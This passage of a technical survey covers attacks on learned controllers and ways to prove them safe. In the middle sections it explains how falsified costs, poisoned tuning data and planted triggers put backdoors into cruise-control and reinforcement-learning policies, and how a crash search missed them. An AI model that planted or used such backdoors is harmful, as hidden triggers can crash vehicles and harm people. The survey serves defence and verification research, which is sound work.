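The test used a simulated pendulum balanced on a cart, after an attack that subtracted the cart's position from its recorded speed. An ordinary controller of this type diverged in all 20 trials. A controller that permanently ignored the unprotected data followed its target but broke the speed limit. The new controller broke the limit slightly at the start and respected it after the repair. With the test's settings, the theory requires at most 39 steps of live data, about four seconds.

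Those first seconds matter if a single violation can break the plant. The method also assumes that the protected outputs are enough to determine the full state, that the plant is linear and noise-free, and that the live sensor readings are correct. An attacker who alters both the file and the live sensors, as in the stealthy attacks on operating plants, could corrupt the repair. With noise, the reconstruction is no longer exact, and Shinohara and colleagues leave that case open.

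### Falsified cost signals

A learner that receives accurate states can still learn the wrong goal if the costs it receives are falsified. *Reinforcement Learning for Linear Quadratic Control is Vulnerable Under Cost Manipulation* (Huang and Zhu, 2022) studies an attacker who changes only the reported costs, which may come from a remote plant over a network or from people rating a robot's behaviour.

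If the attacker in the running example reports (x − 1)² instead of x², the learner tries to hold the plant near an error of 1. The false costs are consistent with the states and actions, so a consistency check would not detect them. Huang and Zhu show that finding the smallest falsification that produces a chosen policy is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves reliably.

In one simulation, a learner had to bring a vehicle to the origin in three-dimensional space. The attacker changed the 400 recorded costs by 2.3% overall, and the learned controller drove the vehicle to a dangerous position at (1, 0, −1) and kept it there. The vehicle's response to deviations was as stable as before, so the controller would have passed a stability test. A second learner, which updated its policy during operation, learned almost the same bad policy from false costs.

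The attacker can't produce every policy this way. The falsified cost must still be quadratic, with a positive penalty on actions and no reward for large states, and only some gains are optimal for such a cost. In the running example without discounting, these are the gains between about 0.37 and 1.2. All of them stabilise the plant while the motor is unsaturated. However, the weakest gain reduces the largest steady push that the plant can withstand from 0.714 to about 0.45, so the attacker can remove much of the safety margin without making the loop unstable.

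Such a cost can make a destabilising gain optimal when the learner discounts future costs heavily, although Huang and Zhu state that none can. With a discount factor of 0.8, raising the effort term from 1.8u² to more than 100u² makes the running example's learner choose a gain below 0.2, and the plant diverges. With a factor of 0.5, any effort term above 6.25u² is enough. With factors above 5/6, no effort term can destabilise the plant.

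They also prove that a small falsification of the costs causes only a bounded change in the policy. This helps protect against accidental errors, but it doesn't guarantee that the changed policy is safe, as the vehicle example shows.

### A backdoor in cruise control and lane keeping

Testing will probably catch a poisoned controller that always fails. It may miss a backdoor, which is a hidden fault that leaves the controller behaving normally until a particular signal, the trigger, appears.

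A simple linear rule can contain a backdoor. If we ignore the clip, the rule −2.1x makes the running example follow x(t+1) = −0.9x(t) + w(t). A steady push w produces an error of only 0.53w, compared with 2w under −0.7x, so a test with steady pushes favours −2.1x. The trigger is a push that changes direction at every step, which builds the error up to 10w, compared with 0.67w under −0.7x.

*BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) plants such a resonance in two common types of car controller: PID, which acts on the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change, and LQR, a linear rule that minimises a quadratic cost. The attacker alters part of the tuning data, with a limit on the size of each change, to maximise the largest gain at any frequency. After every adjustment, the attack program checks that the closed loop is still stable.

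In the cruise control attack, the attacker drives ahead of two other cars and rhythmically brakes and accelerates. The middle car, an ordinary one, copies this motion through its own cruise control and so passes the signal on to the victim behind it. In one simulation, with one cycle about every 11 seconds, the victim kept braking when the middle car sped up, then accelerated to 100 km/h as the middle car slowed down. It hit the middle car at a speed difference of about 19 km/h, and the attacker drove on undamaged.

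| Attacker's maximum acceleration | Crashes, poisoned PID | Crashes, poisoned LQR | Crashes, clean controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 3 m/s² | 33% | 78% | 0% |
| 3.5 to 5 m/s² | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The manoeuvre didn't have to be exact. Moderate random errors in the attacker's acceleration didn't change the number of crashes, and about 60% of the crashes still happened with larger errors.

For lane keeping, patches on the road made the measured lane centre swing from side to side. With the poisoned PID controller, 62% of the car's width crossed into the next lane, and with the poisoned LQR controller, 43% did. With clean controllers, the car only touched the lane marking, because Burbano and colleagues had set the attack to be just strong enough to push it that far.

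They also tested a poisoned cruise controller on two small wheeled robots. The robot using it crashed in 50% of runs when the robot ahead varied its speed by up to 0.25 m/s, and in every run at 0.5 and 0.75 m/s. With a clean controller, it never crashed. These tests show that the effect also occurs with real sensors and motors, though only at low speed and in few runs.

### Why the search missed it

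Burbano and colleagues let Acero, a falsification tool for autonomous vehicles, control the attacking car and search for crashes. Over 30 runs and more than 15 hours of searching per controller, it found one crash with the poisoned PID controller and none with the LQR controller. At every step, Acero chose the action that most reduced the time to collision. The trigger first has to increase that time, so Acero kept rejecting the moves that lead to the crash.

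This result is stronger evidence about the search strategy than about backdoors in general. For a linear controller with few parameters, an engineer can plot the closed loop's gain at every frequency and look for the peak that the attack created. The poisoned LQR cruise controller amplified signals at its worst frequency by a factor of about 5. A search that tries rhythmic inputs would also be much more likely to find the backdoor than one that looks a single step ahead.

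Regularisation reduced the peak for both lane-keeping controllers and for the PID cruise controller, but not for the LQR cruise controller. For that type, Burbano and colleagues propose a design that keeps the gain below a chosen limit for every possible change to the data up to a given size. The designer has to guess that size correctly. Their simulated vehicles had no anomaly detection or evasive function, so the crash rates don't describe vehicles with those protections.

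### Hidden triggers in reinforcement learning policies

Neural network policies offer far more places to hide a backdoor, and no simple frequency plot reveals it. *PNAct* (2025), which extends backdoor attacks to safe reinforcement learning, describes how a backdoor could reach a user who outsources training or downloads a trained policy. The supplier plants the backdoor before delivering the policy, and someone later activates it by altering the policy's input or placing something in its surroundings.

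*BehaviorGuard* (2026) distinguishes instant triggers, such as a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the corner of an image, from triggers that unfold as a sequence of actions over several steps. In its review of earlier attacks, *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) explains that an opponent's moves can form such a sequence in competitive tasks. Each move looks ordinary on its own, so the defender has no strange object to find.

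To plant a backdoor, the attacker typically inserts a trigger into some training observations and changes the rewards so that the policy learns to take the attacker's chosen action when it sees the trigger. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) describes how later methods poison fewer samples by selecting the states that influence training most. Ordinary training scores reveal little about the backdoor because the policy behaves normally whenever the trigger is absent. Averaging over random disturbances can similarly miss a failure caused by a steady push, but a backdoor is a failure that someone has introduced deliberately.

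There is still little evidence for physical systems. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* points out that most experiments use Atari-style games or simplified control tasks in which the attacker controls everything the policy observes. Its own attack outperformed earlier methods on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot.

Clean training data don't rule out a backdoor either. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes an attacker who changes a policy's weights after harmless training, so that a trigger in the observed state produces a chosen action. Rules on the provenance of training data would miss this attack unless they also covered the finished policy file. *BehaviorGuard* and *Plan2Cleanse* propose defences that work while the policy is running, and *Plan2Cleanse* does this by planning ahead from the current situation. For a machine that can fall or crash within a second,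 such a defence has to respond before the triggered actions make recovery impossible.

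## Proving limits on a finished controller

Suppose an examiner receives a controller from a supplier and is not allowed to change it. The examiner might not know where the training data came from or whether someone altered the network after training. But with the finished network and a model of the plant, the examiner can try to prove that no allowed input leads to a failure. Such a proof also rules out a backdoor if it covers the inputs that would trigger the backdoor.

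### Bounding what a network can output

A neural network alternates weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function. The most common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Two ReLUs are enough to write the running example's clipped rule as a network:

u = 1 − ReLU(0.7x + 1) + ReLU(0.7x − 1).

A verifier bounds the output for a whole range of inputs by computing the range of values at each step of the calculation. If the error x is between −1.2 and 1.2, the first ReLU receives values from 0.16 to 1.84 and leaves them unchanged. The second receives only negative values and outputs zero. The action u is therefore between −0.84 and 0.84.

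Interval arithmetic bounds the next state by adding the worst case of each term. With pushes of up to 0.6, that gives 1.44 + 0.84 + 0.6 = 2.88. This bound is valid but much too high, because u reaches 0.84 only when x is −1.2, where 1.2x is −1.44. Linear bound propagation instead expresses each quantity in terms of the original input. Since u = −0.7x on this range, 1.2x + u is 0.5x, and the next state is at most 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.

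If a ReLU's input can have either sign, no single line describes its output, so the verifier encloses the output between two lines. For inputs from −0.4 to 2.4, the upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends, and the lower line passes through the origin with any slope between 0 and 1. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* how the leading verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, optimises such bounds throughout the network.

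### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into parts. It can divide the range of inputs, or it can treat the positive and negative cases of one ReLU separately, since the ReLU is exactly linear in each. It sets aside every part it can prove and splits the rest again, until it has proved every part or found a counterexample. If it runs out of time first, it returns "unknown".

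Plain interval arithmetic also works on the running example if the verifier splits the range finely enough. Suppose pushes are limited to 0.5 and the claim is that errors within ±1.2 stay there. The true maximum is 1.1, but interval arithmetic gives a bound of 2.78 for the whole range. The verifier can prove the claim with 12 parts if it halves only the parts that fail, but needs 17 if it cuts the range into equal parts.

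The number of cases an exact verifier has to check can double with every ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative. Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, point out that exact verification is NP-complete, which makes it hard to scale to large, deep networks. Many tools therefore accept looser bounds in exchange for speed.

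### Following the plant over time

A controller acts repeatedly, and each action affects its next input. A verifier can account for this by computing reachable sets. It bounds all the states the plant can be in after one step, uses that bound as the starting set for the next step, and so on.

In the running example, with the plant starting from rest and pushes of up to 0.6, the true reachable sets are ±0.6, ±0.9 and ±1.05, approaching ±1.2. Plain interval arithmetic gives ±0.6, ±1.74, ±3.69 and ±6.03. By the fourth step, its set includes states from which the motor could never bring the plant back, although the plant cannot get near them. Such overestimates can cause false alarms but can't make an unsafe controller look safe.

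Better tools use shapes that preserve the relationship between variables, such as a large error coming with a strong opposing action. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses zonotopes, which are roughly boxes that can slant and have extra pairs of parallel sides. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of using CORA to check that a car controlled by a neural network keeps a safe distance over some period.

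This kind of analysis covers a fixed number of steps, so it can miss a slow divergence, such as the one a steady push of 0.72 causes in the running example.

### Sets the plant never leaves

A set of states is forward-invariant if, for every state in it and every allowed disturbance, the next state is also in it. Checking this single step gives a guarantee with no time limit, because the same condition applies again at each new state.

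In the running example, the interval from −1.2 to 1.2 passes for pushes of at most 0.6, because the next error is at most 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.2.

Finding a suitable set is the hard part. The interval ±1 fails because an error of 1 can become 1.1, but this failure doesn't mean the controller is unsafe. Every interval from ±1.2 to ±2 passes. The smallest of these gives the tightest limit on the error, and the largest covers the most starting states. If pushes can reach 0.8, no bounded interval passes.

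The test can also expose faults that training missed. The network that matches −0.7x up to an error of 1.43 and then fades to zero at 2 passes the test on ±1.4 but fails it on ±1.9. The clipped rule passes on both ranges.

Wang and colleagues extended the idea to a given neural network controller with bounded disturbances at every step. They first choose limits for the readings and the actions. They then use a network verifier to check that readings within their limit produce actions within theirs, and use the plant's equations to check that those actions, together with the disturbances, keep the readings within their limit. If both checks succeed, neither signal can be the first to exceed its limit.

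On cart-pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, one result was five times better than a traditional bound based on how sharply the network can respond. The plant must be linear, apart from a modelling error with a known bound.

### Reshaping the state space

For plants with several state variables, a box is usually the wrong shape for a forward-invariant set. Suppose a box contains all pendulum states up to a certain angle and speed. A pendulum that is at the largest angle and still swinging outwards leaves the box at the next step, unless the controller can stop it within that step. But alpha-beta-CROWN requires a box as its input region.

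Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, solve this by changing the coordinates. They consider the case where a supplier provides the controller and a regulator has to assess it as it is. An invertible neural network maps each state to exactly one point in a new space and can map that point back.

1. They fix a cube in the new space as the candidate set.
2. They train the invertible network so that the cube looks forward-invariant. The training follows sample points from the cube for three steps and penalises any that leave a slightly smaller cube. The samples include points on the boundary, points that an adversarial search has found and difficult points from earlier rounds.
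3. They combine three functions into one: convert a point back to the original state, advance the plant and its controller by one step, and convert the result to the new space.
4. Alpha-beta-CROWN then tries to prove that this combined function maps the cube into itself. If it succeeds, the cube corresponds to a forward-invariant set of the original system, usually with an irregular shape.

Training only produces a promising candidate, and the guarantee comes entirely from the last step. The supplier's controller stays the same throughout.

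The method succeeded on all 45 test systems: 20 pendulums with two state variables each, 20 cart-poles with four, and 5 simulated vertical take-off aircraft with six. The controllers had 128 neurons for the first two tasks and 24 for the aircraft. The baseline found no set for any of them, but this comparison is weak because the baseline is designed to train the controller together with a Lyapunov function, and Song and colleagues had to freeze the controller.

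The sets also had between 3.7% and 150% of the volume that domain experts preferred for pendulums and cart-poles, but only about 0.02% for the aircraft. The aircraft sets are thin rather than short, and fill roughly 0.3% of the smallest box that contains them. An aircraft could therefore have every state variable within its normal range and still be outside the proven set. An operator can check a state by converting it to the new space and seeing whether it falls inside the cube.

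### What the 45 proofs cover

The proofs do not cover disturbances, because the plant model has no disturbance term. In the running example without pushes, the interval ±4.9 passes the one-step test, because an error of 4.9 becomes 4.88. But a steady push of 0.03 makes the plant diverge from an error of 4.9. With pushes of up to 0.6, the largest interval that passes is ±2.

An examiner could add the disturbance as an extra input and run the verifier over its whole range. The result of Wang and colleagues includes disturbances but requires a nearly linear plant, whereas Song and colleagues handle strongly nonlinear ones. A regulator would normally need a guarantee that covers both disturbances and strongly nonlinear plants.

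The proofs also apply only at the moments when the controller samples the state. Song and colleagues explain how to extend them to the time between samples. The examiner bounds how far the plant can move in that time, enlarges the set by that amount and checks that the enlarged set contains no unsafe state. For example, a pendulum that turns at up to 1.5 radians per second and is sampled 20 times a second can move at most 0.075 radians between samples. Song and colleagues assume that standard methods can compute this bound, but in their trials they do not compute it or check against specified unsafe states.

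The 45 successes prove that undisturbed simulations never leave certain sets. No number of test runs could establish this, but it does not guarantee that a physical machine is safe.

### The least sensor noise that causes a failure

For controllers that choose from a short list of actions, a tree search can find the smallest sensor error that causes a failure. Attacks like those in the quadruped study cannot establish this minimum, because a stronger attack might succeed with smaller errors.

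At each state, a network verifier finds the smallest error in the sensor readings that would make the controller choose each of the other actions. A search simulates these actions and always extends the branch that needs the least noise, measured by the largest error on that branch. The first branch to reach a failure gives the minimum noise that can cause one, because the search has already explored every branch that needs less. If the search stops before finding a failure, noise below the level reached so far is proved safe for that starting state and run length.

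The table gives the main results, with noise as a percentage of each sensor's range.

| System | Result |
|---|---|
| Cart-pole, runs of up to 15 steps | Failure needs 1.6% noise |
| Lunar lander | Many starting states crash without any noise, others only with noise |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Collision needs 0.63% noise |

In the aircraft test, an error of about 5 degrees in the reading of the other aircraft's direction was enough to cause a collision, even when all other readings were exact.

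The cart-pole result also provides a benchmark for ordinary attacks. A learned attacker first succeeded at 1.65% noise, very close to the minimum. Two simpler attacks needed 13.2% and 14.7%. A tester who relied on either simpler attack would have overestimated the controller's tolerance by a factor of eight or nine.

The minimum holds only for the starting states (or, in the aircraft test, the final collision states) that the search examined. The method covers a range of states by sampling, so it could miss a worse case between samples. It also assumes that the simulator is correct and that no other disturbance acts on the plant. In a separate formation-flying task, researchers replaced continuous controls with 16 fixed combinations so that the search could handle them. When they applied the resulting noise to the original continuous controller, the aircraft came closer together but did not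 collide.

### What verifiers can solve

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers, gives the broadest comparison of these tools. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on a main set of 3,373 tasks. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved the most, with 3,164 (94%). Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

Four of the benchmarks concern control.

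| Benchmark | Network inputs and size | Tasks | Tools that solved all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 inputs, 300 neurons | 186 | 3 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks (cersyve) | 2 to 6 inputs, 1,000 to 4,000 parameters | 12 | 3 |
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor (LSNC-ReLU) | 6 inputs, 275 parameters | 80 | 2 |
| Camera-based aircraft taxiing (LinearizeNN) | 4 inputs, 203,000 parameters | 60 | 9 |

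When researchers introduced the collision avoidance tasks, some took days to solve and others never finished. Three tools now solve every task within a time limit of about two minutes. Kaulen and colleagues also describe a technique, new in 2025, that more than halved alpha-beta-CROWN's running time on proofs with Lyapunov functions.

The cersyve tasks are closest to the one-step test. Each combines the plant, the controller and a candidate safety certificate in a single network, and the goal is to check whether the certificate satisfies the safety constraint and forward invariance everywhere in a bounded region. Six of the 12 candidates were false, so a trained certificate is not evidence of safety until someone has verified it.

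The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The quadrotor network has 275, but no tool except the two winners proved any of its 68 true properties. Four tools solved at least 15 of 18 tasks on an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The image tasks cover small changes to one picture, whereas a stability proof has to cover a whole region of states.

VNN-COMP tasks cover a controller's behavior over many steps only if the task's author builds those steps into the network. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes a separate annual competition, ARCH-COMP, which has a category for plants with neural network controllers. That category provides a more direct comparison of tools that compute reachable sets.

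### Mistakes by the verifiers

A verifier is software and can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. An early version of Agate with a known bug gave 955 such answers, NeuralSAT gave 94, and alpha-beta-CROWN gave one. nnenum gave 58, including one on the collision avoidance networks. The minimum-noise search relied on an earlier version of nnenum.

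Running the network on a reported counterexample shows whether it fails, but a reported proof is much harder to check. On a benchmark of image classifiers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, while the next best tool proved 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so the competition counted all 200 as correct. They may well be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed most tasks with known counterexamples, so the benchmark is a poor test of whether a tool reports false proofs.

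SobolBox solved all the taxiing tasks, but it bases its positive answers on sampling, so they are not proofs even when they are right. An examiner should therefore know how a tool reaches its answers, and preferably confirm important results with a second, independently written verifier. A stronger remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition, is to require tools to output a proof that can be checked separately.

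### From the model to the machine

Even a correct proof applies only to the mathematical model given to the verifier. In the running example, the proof that the error stays within ±1.2 assumes that the plant multiplies its error by 1.2 at each step. If the real factor is 1.25, pushes of up to 0.6 can take the error to 1.33. If the factor is 1.3, a steady push of 0.6 makes the plant diverge.

The examiner can allow for this by proving the result for a range of factors. The interval ±1.4 passes for every factor from 1.2 to 1.25. But someone still has to justify that range with measurements, and an adversary may be able to push the plant outside the measured conditions. The quadrotor benchmark has a similar gap, because a small neural network replaces the quadrotor's equations and the proof does not cover the difference between the two.

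Rounding creates another gap, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic and computers round. The running example's test on ±1.2 has no slack, since 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.6 is exactly 1.2, so a tiny rounding error could change the result. The interval ±1.3 leaves a slack of 0.05 and avoids the problem. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that slightly violated a task's constraints, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy its constraints exactly, but the organisers acknowledge that rounding can still decide borderline cases.

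The installed controller may also round differently from the verified one, especially if the supplier has stored its numbers with fewer digits so that it runs on a small computer. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* lists separate tools for networks stored this way.

A proof must allow for sensor errors separately. In the running example, the smallest interval that passes grows from ±1.2 to ±1.9 if readings can be wrong by up to 0.5, and no bounded interval passes if the error can exceed about 0.57. The hidden offset in a stealthy sensor attack grows past any such limit, so a proof that assumes bounded sensor errors does not cover it.

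Controllers that rely on cameras are harder still to verify, because nobody can specify every image a camera might capture of a runway. In the taxiing benchmark, a second neural network generates images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing other variations in the scene. The proof covers only the images this network can generate, which may not include an unusual shadow or a sticker on the runway.

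The amount of computation can also grow rapidly with the number of state variables. If the range of each variable is split into 17 equal parts, as in the interval arithmetic example, two variables need 289 parts and six need about 24 million. Better bounds and selective splitting greatly reduce these numbers, but the published control proofs described here cover at most six state variables. A four-legged robot with three joints per leg has 24 joint angles and speeds, not counting the position and motion of its body.

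## Training a controller together with a proof of stability

A designer who is still training a controller can change it until a proof succeeds, whereas an examiner whose proof about a finished controller fails can only reject the controller or try another method. The usual approach is to train the controller together with a certificate V, a function that assigns each state a number that behaves like stored energy. If V meets its conditions at every step, no trajectory in the region it covers has unbounded cost. Ordinary reinforcement learning provides no such guarantee, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists no built-in guarantee for reinforcement learning that works without a model of the plant.

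### The conditions on V

A Lyapunov function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. In the running example without pushes, V = x² falls to a quarter of its value at each step while the motor is unsaturated. A falling V does not by itself keep the plant out of danger. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) point out in *Neural Lyapunov Control* that the plant can stray a long way before it comes back. The designer therefore picks a level c so that every state with V below c lies in the region where V provably falls. V can't rise past c from any of these states, so they form a forward-invariant set.

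A disturbance can push V up, so the condition needs an allowance for it. Input-to-state stability means that the error is at most the sum of two terms, one that depends on the starting state and dies out, and one that depends on the largest disturbance. For the unsaturated running example, V = |x| proves it, because

V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) ≤ −0.5|x(t)| + |w(t)|.

Applying this repeatedly gives |x(t)| ≤ 0.5ᵗ|x(0)| + 2W if no push exceeds W, so the running cost x² is also bounded. For random disturbances, the corresponding theorem in Schoellig and colleagues' paper bounds the long-run average cost, but a rare run can still have a very high cost.

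### Proving a gain by adding up steps

Dissipativity is a more general condition. It limits the rise of V at each step to a supply rate, a formula that the designer chooses to express the property they want. To prove that the running example has a gain of at most 2, the designer needs

V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) ≤ 4w(t)² − x(t)².

V = 2x² works. With x(t+1) = 0.5x + w, the left side is

2(0.5x + w)² − 2x² = 2w² + 2xw − 1.5x²,

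and the right side exceeds it by

2w² − 2xw + 0.5x² = 0.5(x − 2w)².

A square is never negative, so the inequality holds for every x and w. When the designer adds it up over K steps, all the intermediate values of V cancel, leaving

V(x(K)) − V(x(0)) ≤ 4 × (sum of w²) − (sum of x²).

V is zero when the plant starts at rest and is never negative, so the sum of x² is at most four times the sum of w². Taking square roots gives a gain of at most 2. No smaller gain is possible, because a constant disturbance w holds the plant at x = 2w, where the slack is zero.

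This gain compares sums of squares, so it gives only a weak limit on peaks. For example, the squares of sixteen pushes of 0.6 add up to 5.76, so the inequality shows only that the error stays below 3.4, although the true limit is 1.2.

The algebra also assumes that the controller applies −0.7x, but its output is clipped once the error exceeds 10/7. At an error of 2 with a push of 1.4, the plant moves to 2.8 and V rises by 7.68, twice the 3.84 that the inequality allows. If no push exceeds 5/7, however, an error that starts within 10/7 stays within it, since 0.5 × 10/7 + 5/7 = 10/7, and the proof then covers the clipped controller.

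Without a limit on the pushes, no certificate could prove a finite gain for this plant. With a single push of 6, the sum of squared pushes is only 36, but the error passes 5 and then grows forever, so the sum of x² is infinite.

### The training loop

Methods differ in detail, but most follow the same four steps.

1. The designer starts with a controller that works near the target, usually the optimal linear rule for a linear approximation of the plant, and a first guess at V. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, report that joint training from random starting values often fails.
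2. A search looks for counterexamples, which are states (and disturbances, if the proof allows for them) where V breaks its conditions. It typically starts from random points and moves each one in the direction that makes the violation worse.
3. Training adjusts the controller and V to reduce the violations at these points, and the search starts again.
4. Once the search finds nothing, a verifier such as alpha-beta-CROWN tries to prove the conditions for the whole region. If it fails, training resumes, with any new counterexamples added.

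Suppose the designer of the running example wants the error to stay within ±1 under pushes of up to 0.8, and starts from the rule u = −0.7x. The search finds that an error of 1 and a push of 0.8 lead to an error of 1.3. Retraining penalises the excess of 0.3 and strengthens the rule until the excess disappears, at u = −x. The next error is then 0.2x + w, which is at most 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, and this completes the proof. The new rule withstands the steady push of 0.8 that made the plant diverge under −0.7x.

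The final proof matters because a search for counterexamples can stop too early. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) ends its first training stage when fewer than 1% of the tested points violate the condition and the set of counterexamples has stopped growing. It is sensible to start refining the controller then, but an adversary could look for the remaining violations.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, trained controllers for a simulated cart-pole in two stages. After the first stage, which doesn't use counterexamples, sampled trajectories converged in every training run, but the verifier could not prove stability in any of them. After the second stage, which uses counterexamples, the verifier proved stability in every run.

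### How the method developed

Chang and colleagues introduced the loop for certificates that are neural networks. They searched for counterexamples with dReal, a solver that decides whether a formula over real numbers can be true. dReal sometimes returns a false counterexample, which only adds a harmless training point, but if it returns none, none exists. They applied the method to landing a drone, steering a vehicle along a path and balancing a jointed robot. The controllers, unlike the certificates, were almost always linear.

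The solver skipped a tiny ball around the target, where V changes too little for reliable arithmetic. Li and colleagues later found that the convergence guarantee was unsound because the controller did not necessarily output the exact action that holds the plant at its target. The target therefore might not be a resting point. Newer designs build this holding action into the network.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, ran the loop with much less computation by using only a fast search during training and running the verifier afterward. Earlier methods unnecessarily required V to fall throughout a box, then certified the largest level set of V that fitted inside it. Yang and colleagues require V to fall only in the set they certify, which may reach the edges of the box. In their example, two errors each shrink by 10% per step.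 The older method certifies a circle inside the box, while theirs certifies the whole box, which has 27% more area.

Yang and colleagues were also the first to certify neural controllers that receive only part of the state, such as a pendulum's angle but not its speed. A second network estimates the rest. The verifier must also track the estimation errors, which doubles the number of variables, as in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024). The proofs by Yang and colleagues assume that only the plant's starting state is uncertain, so they do not cover noisy or false sensor readings.

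Other methods do not require the designer to know the plant's equations. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) learns a model from data, then accounts for a bound on the model's error when proving stability. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses dReal to prove stability for a controlled Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos with three state variables. With either method, poisoned data could lead to a proof that is valid for a different plant from the real one.

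### A certified gain for a pendulum

Yang et al. and Li et al. proved stability assuming no disturbances. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) explains that allowing for disturbances makes both training and verification harder, because V has to meet its condition for every allowed disturbance.

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) certifies a limit on the gain under bounded disturbances. The proof has two parts, as in the running example. It must show that the plant never leaves the certified region under the allowed disturbances and that the dissipation inequality holds throughout that region.

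The plant is a simulated inverted pendulum that weighs 0.15 kilograms and is half a metre long. The motor is barely strong enough to hold it horizontal, and the disturbance is an extra torque of up to a tenth of the motor's limit. The controller is a small network with two internal variables, so the proof covers four state variables in total.

They compared their method with one based on matrix inequalities, which replaces each nonlinear function with the region between two straight lines and proves the result for every function in that region. In the running example, the clipped rule lies between −0.7x and −0.25x for errors of up to 4. A proof using only these bounds must also cover the rule −0.25x, which has a gain of 20. The clipped rule's actual gain from rest is 2 for pushes of up to 5/7.

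The table gives the certified area in the plane of the pendulum's angle (radians) and speed (radians per second). In the last column there is no outside disturbance, but the torque may differ from the command by up to 25%.

| Controller and certificate | Method of proof | Area with gain limit | Area with uncertain torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both initial | Matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Both initial | alpha-beta-CROWN | 8.2 | 6.0 |
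| Initial controller, trained certificate | alpha-beta-CROWN | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| Both trained | alpha-beta-CROWN | 12.5 | 8.1 |

With the gain limit, the final region is 78 times as large as the one from matrix inequalities. Most of this improvement came from the verifier, which certified a region 51 times as large before any training. Training both functions then added about 52%. A search for counterexamples ruled out a region with an area above about 13.1 for the trained pair, so even a perfect verifier could have added only about 5%. With uncertain torque, the final region is only 10 times as large as the one from matrix inequalities.

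The gain limit of 100 is very loose because it permits a root-mean-square state of 7.5, angle and speed combined, under a steady disturbance at the allowed maximum. The proof that the plant stays in the region is therefore more useful protection against damage.

Certified areas are hard to compare between papers. Ledesma Martin and Pauli certified an average area of 821 with their best type of certificate, using a pendulum of the same weight and length, but their motor was eight times as strong and their proof did not include disturbances.

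Their results also show that a neural certificate is not always better than a simple one. The best neural certificate covered about 2.5 times the area of a quadratic V on the pendulum, but on a path-following vehicle the quadratic V covered 2.3 times the area of the best neural one. Like Chang and colleagues, they left out a small neighbourhood of the target, so they did not prove that the plant settles exactly at the target.

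### Controllers that are stable by construction

Some controllers need no search for a certificate because their structure guarantees stability for any network weights. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) uses a controller that contains a model of the plant. At each step, the controller subtracts the model's prediction from the actual state to obtain the latest disturbance. A network with a finite gain computes the action from these disturbances. If the model is exact, the disturbances do not depend on the network's actions, so the network is not part of a feedback loop that could become unstable.

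In principle, every stabilising policy can take this form. But the plant must already be stable or have a basic controller that stabilises it. In the running example, the designer would keep −0.7x and let the network add a correction v. The network's input is x(t+1) − 0.5x(t) − v(t), which equals w(t).

The motor's limit leaves little room for the correction. If pushes can reach 0.6, the basic rule may already need 0.84 of the motor's limit of 1, and a bad correction also makes the error larger. To guarantee that the motor never saturates, the designer has to keep v within about ±0.067.

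Model error is the other weakness. If the plant multiplies its error by 1.25 instead of the modelled 1.2, the network's input becomes w + 0.05x. This input depends on the state, so the network is in a feedback loop again. A network with a gain of 9 or more can then destabilise the plant. Saccani and colleagues leave protection against such errors to future work.

### Replacing a controller during operation

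An operator may want to update a controller while the plant is running, but switching between two controllers can make the plant unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. Suppose a plant has two errors. Controller A makes the first error twice the old second error and sets the second to zero, while controller B does the same with the errors swapped. Either controller alone brings both errors to zero within two steps. If the operator alternates between them, starting with A, the errors go from (0, 1) to (2, 0), (0, 4) and (8, 0), with the nonzero error doubling at every step.

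Saccani and colleagues prove that repeated updates keep the loop stable if update number i satisfies

(gain of the stabilised plant) × (gain of the new controller + 1) × |x| ≤ r(i),

where x is the state at the moment of the switch. The designer chooses the budgets r(i) in advance and sets one upper limit on the gains of all the controllers. If an update would break the condition, the old controller stays in place.

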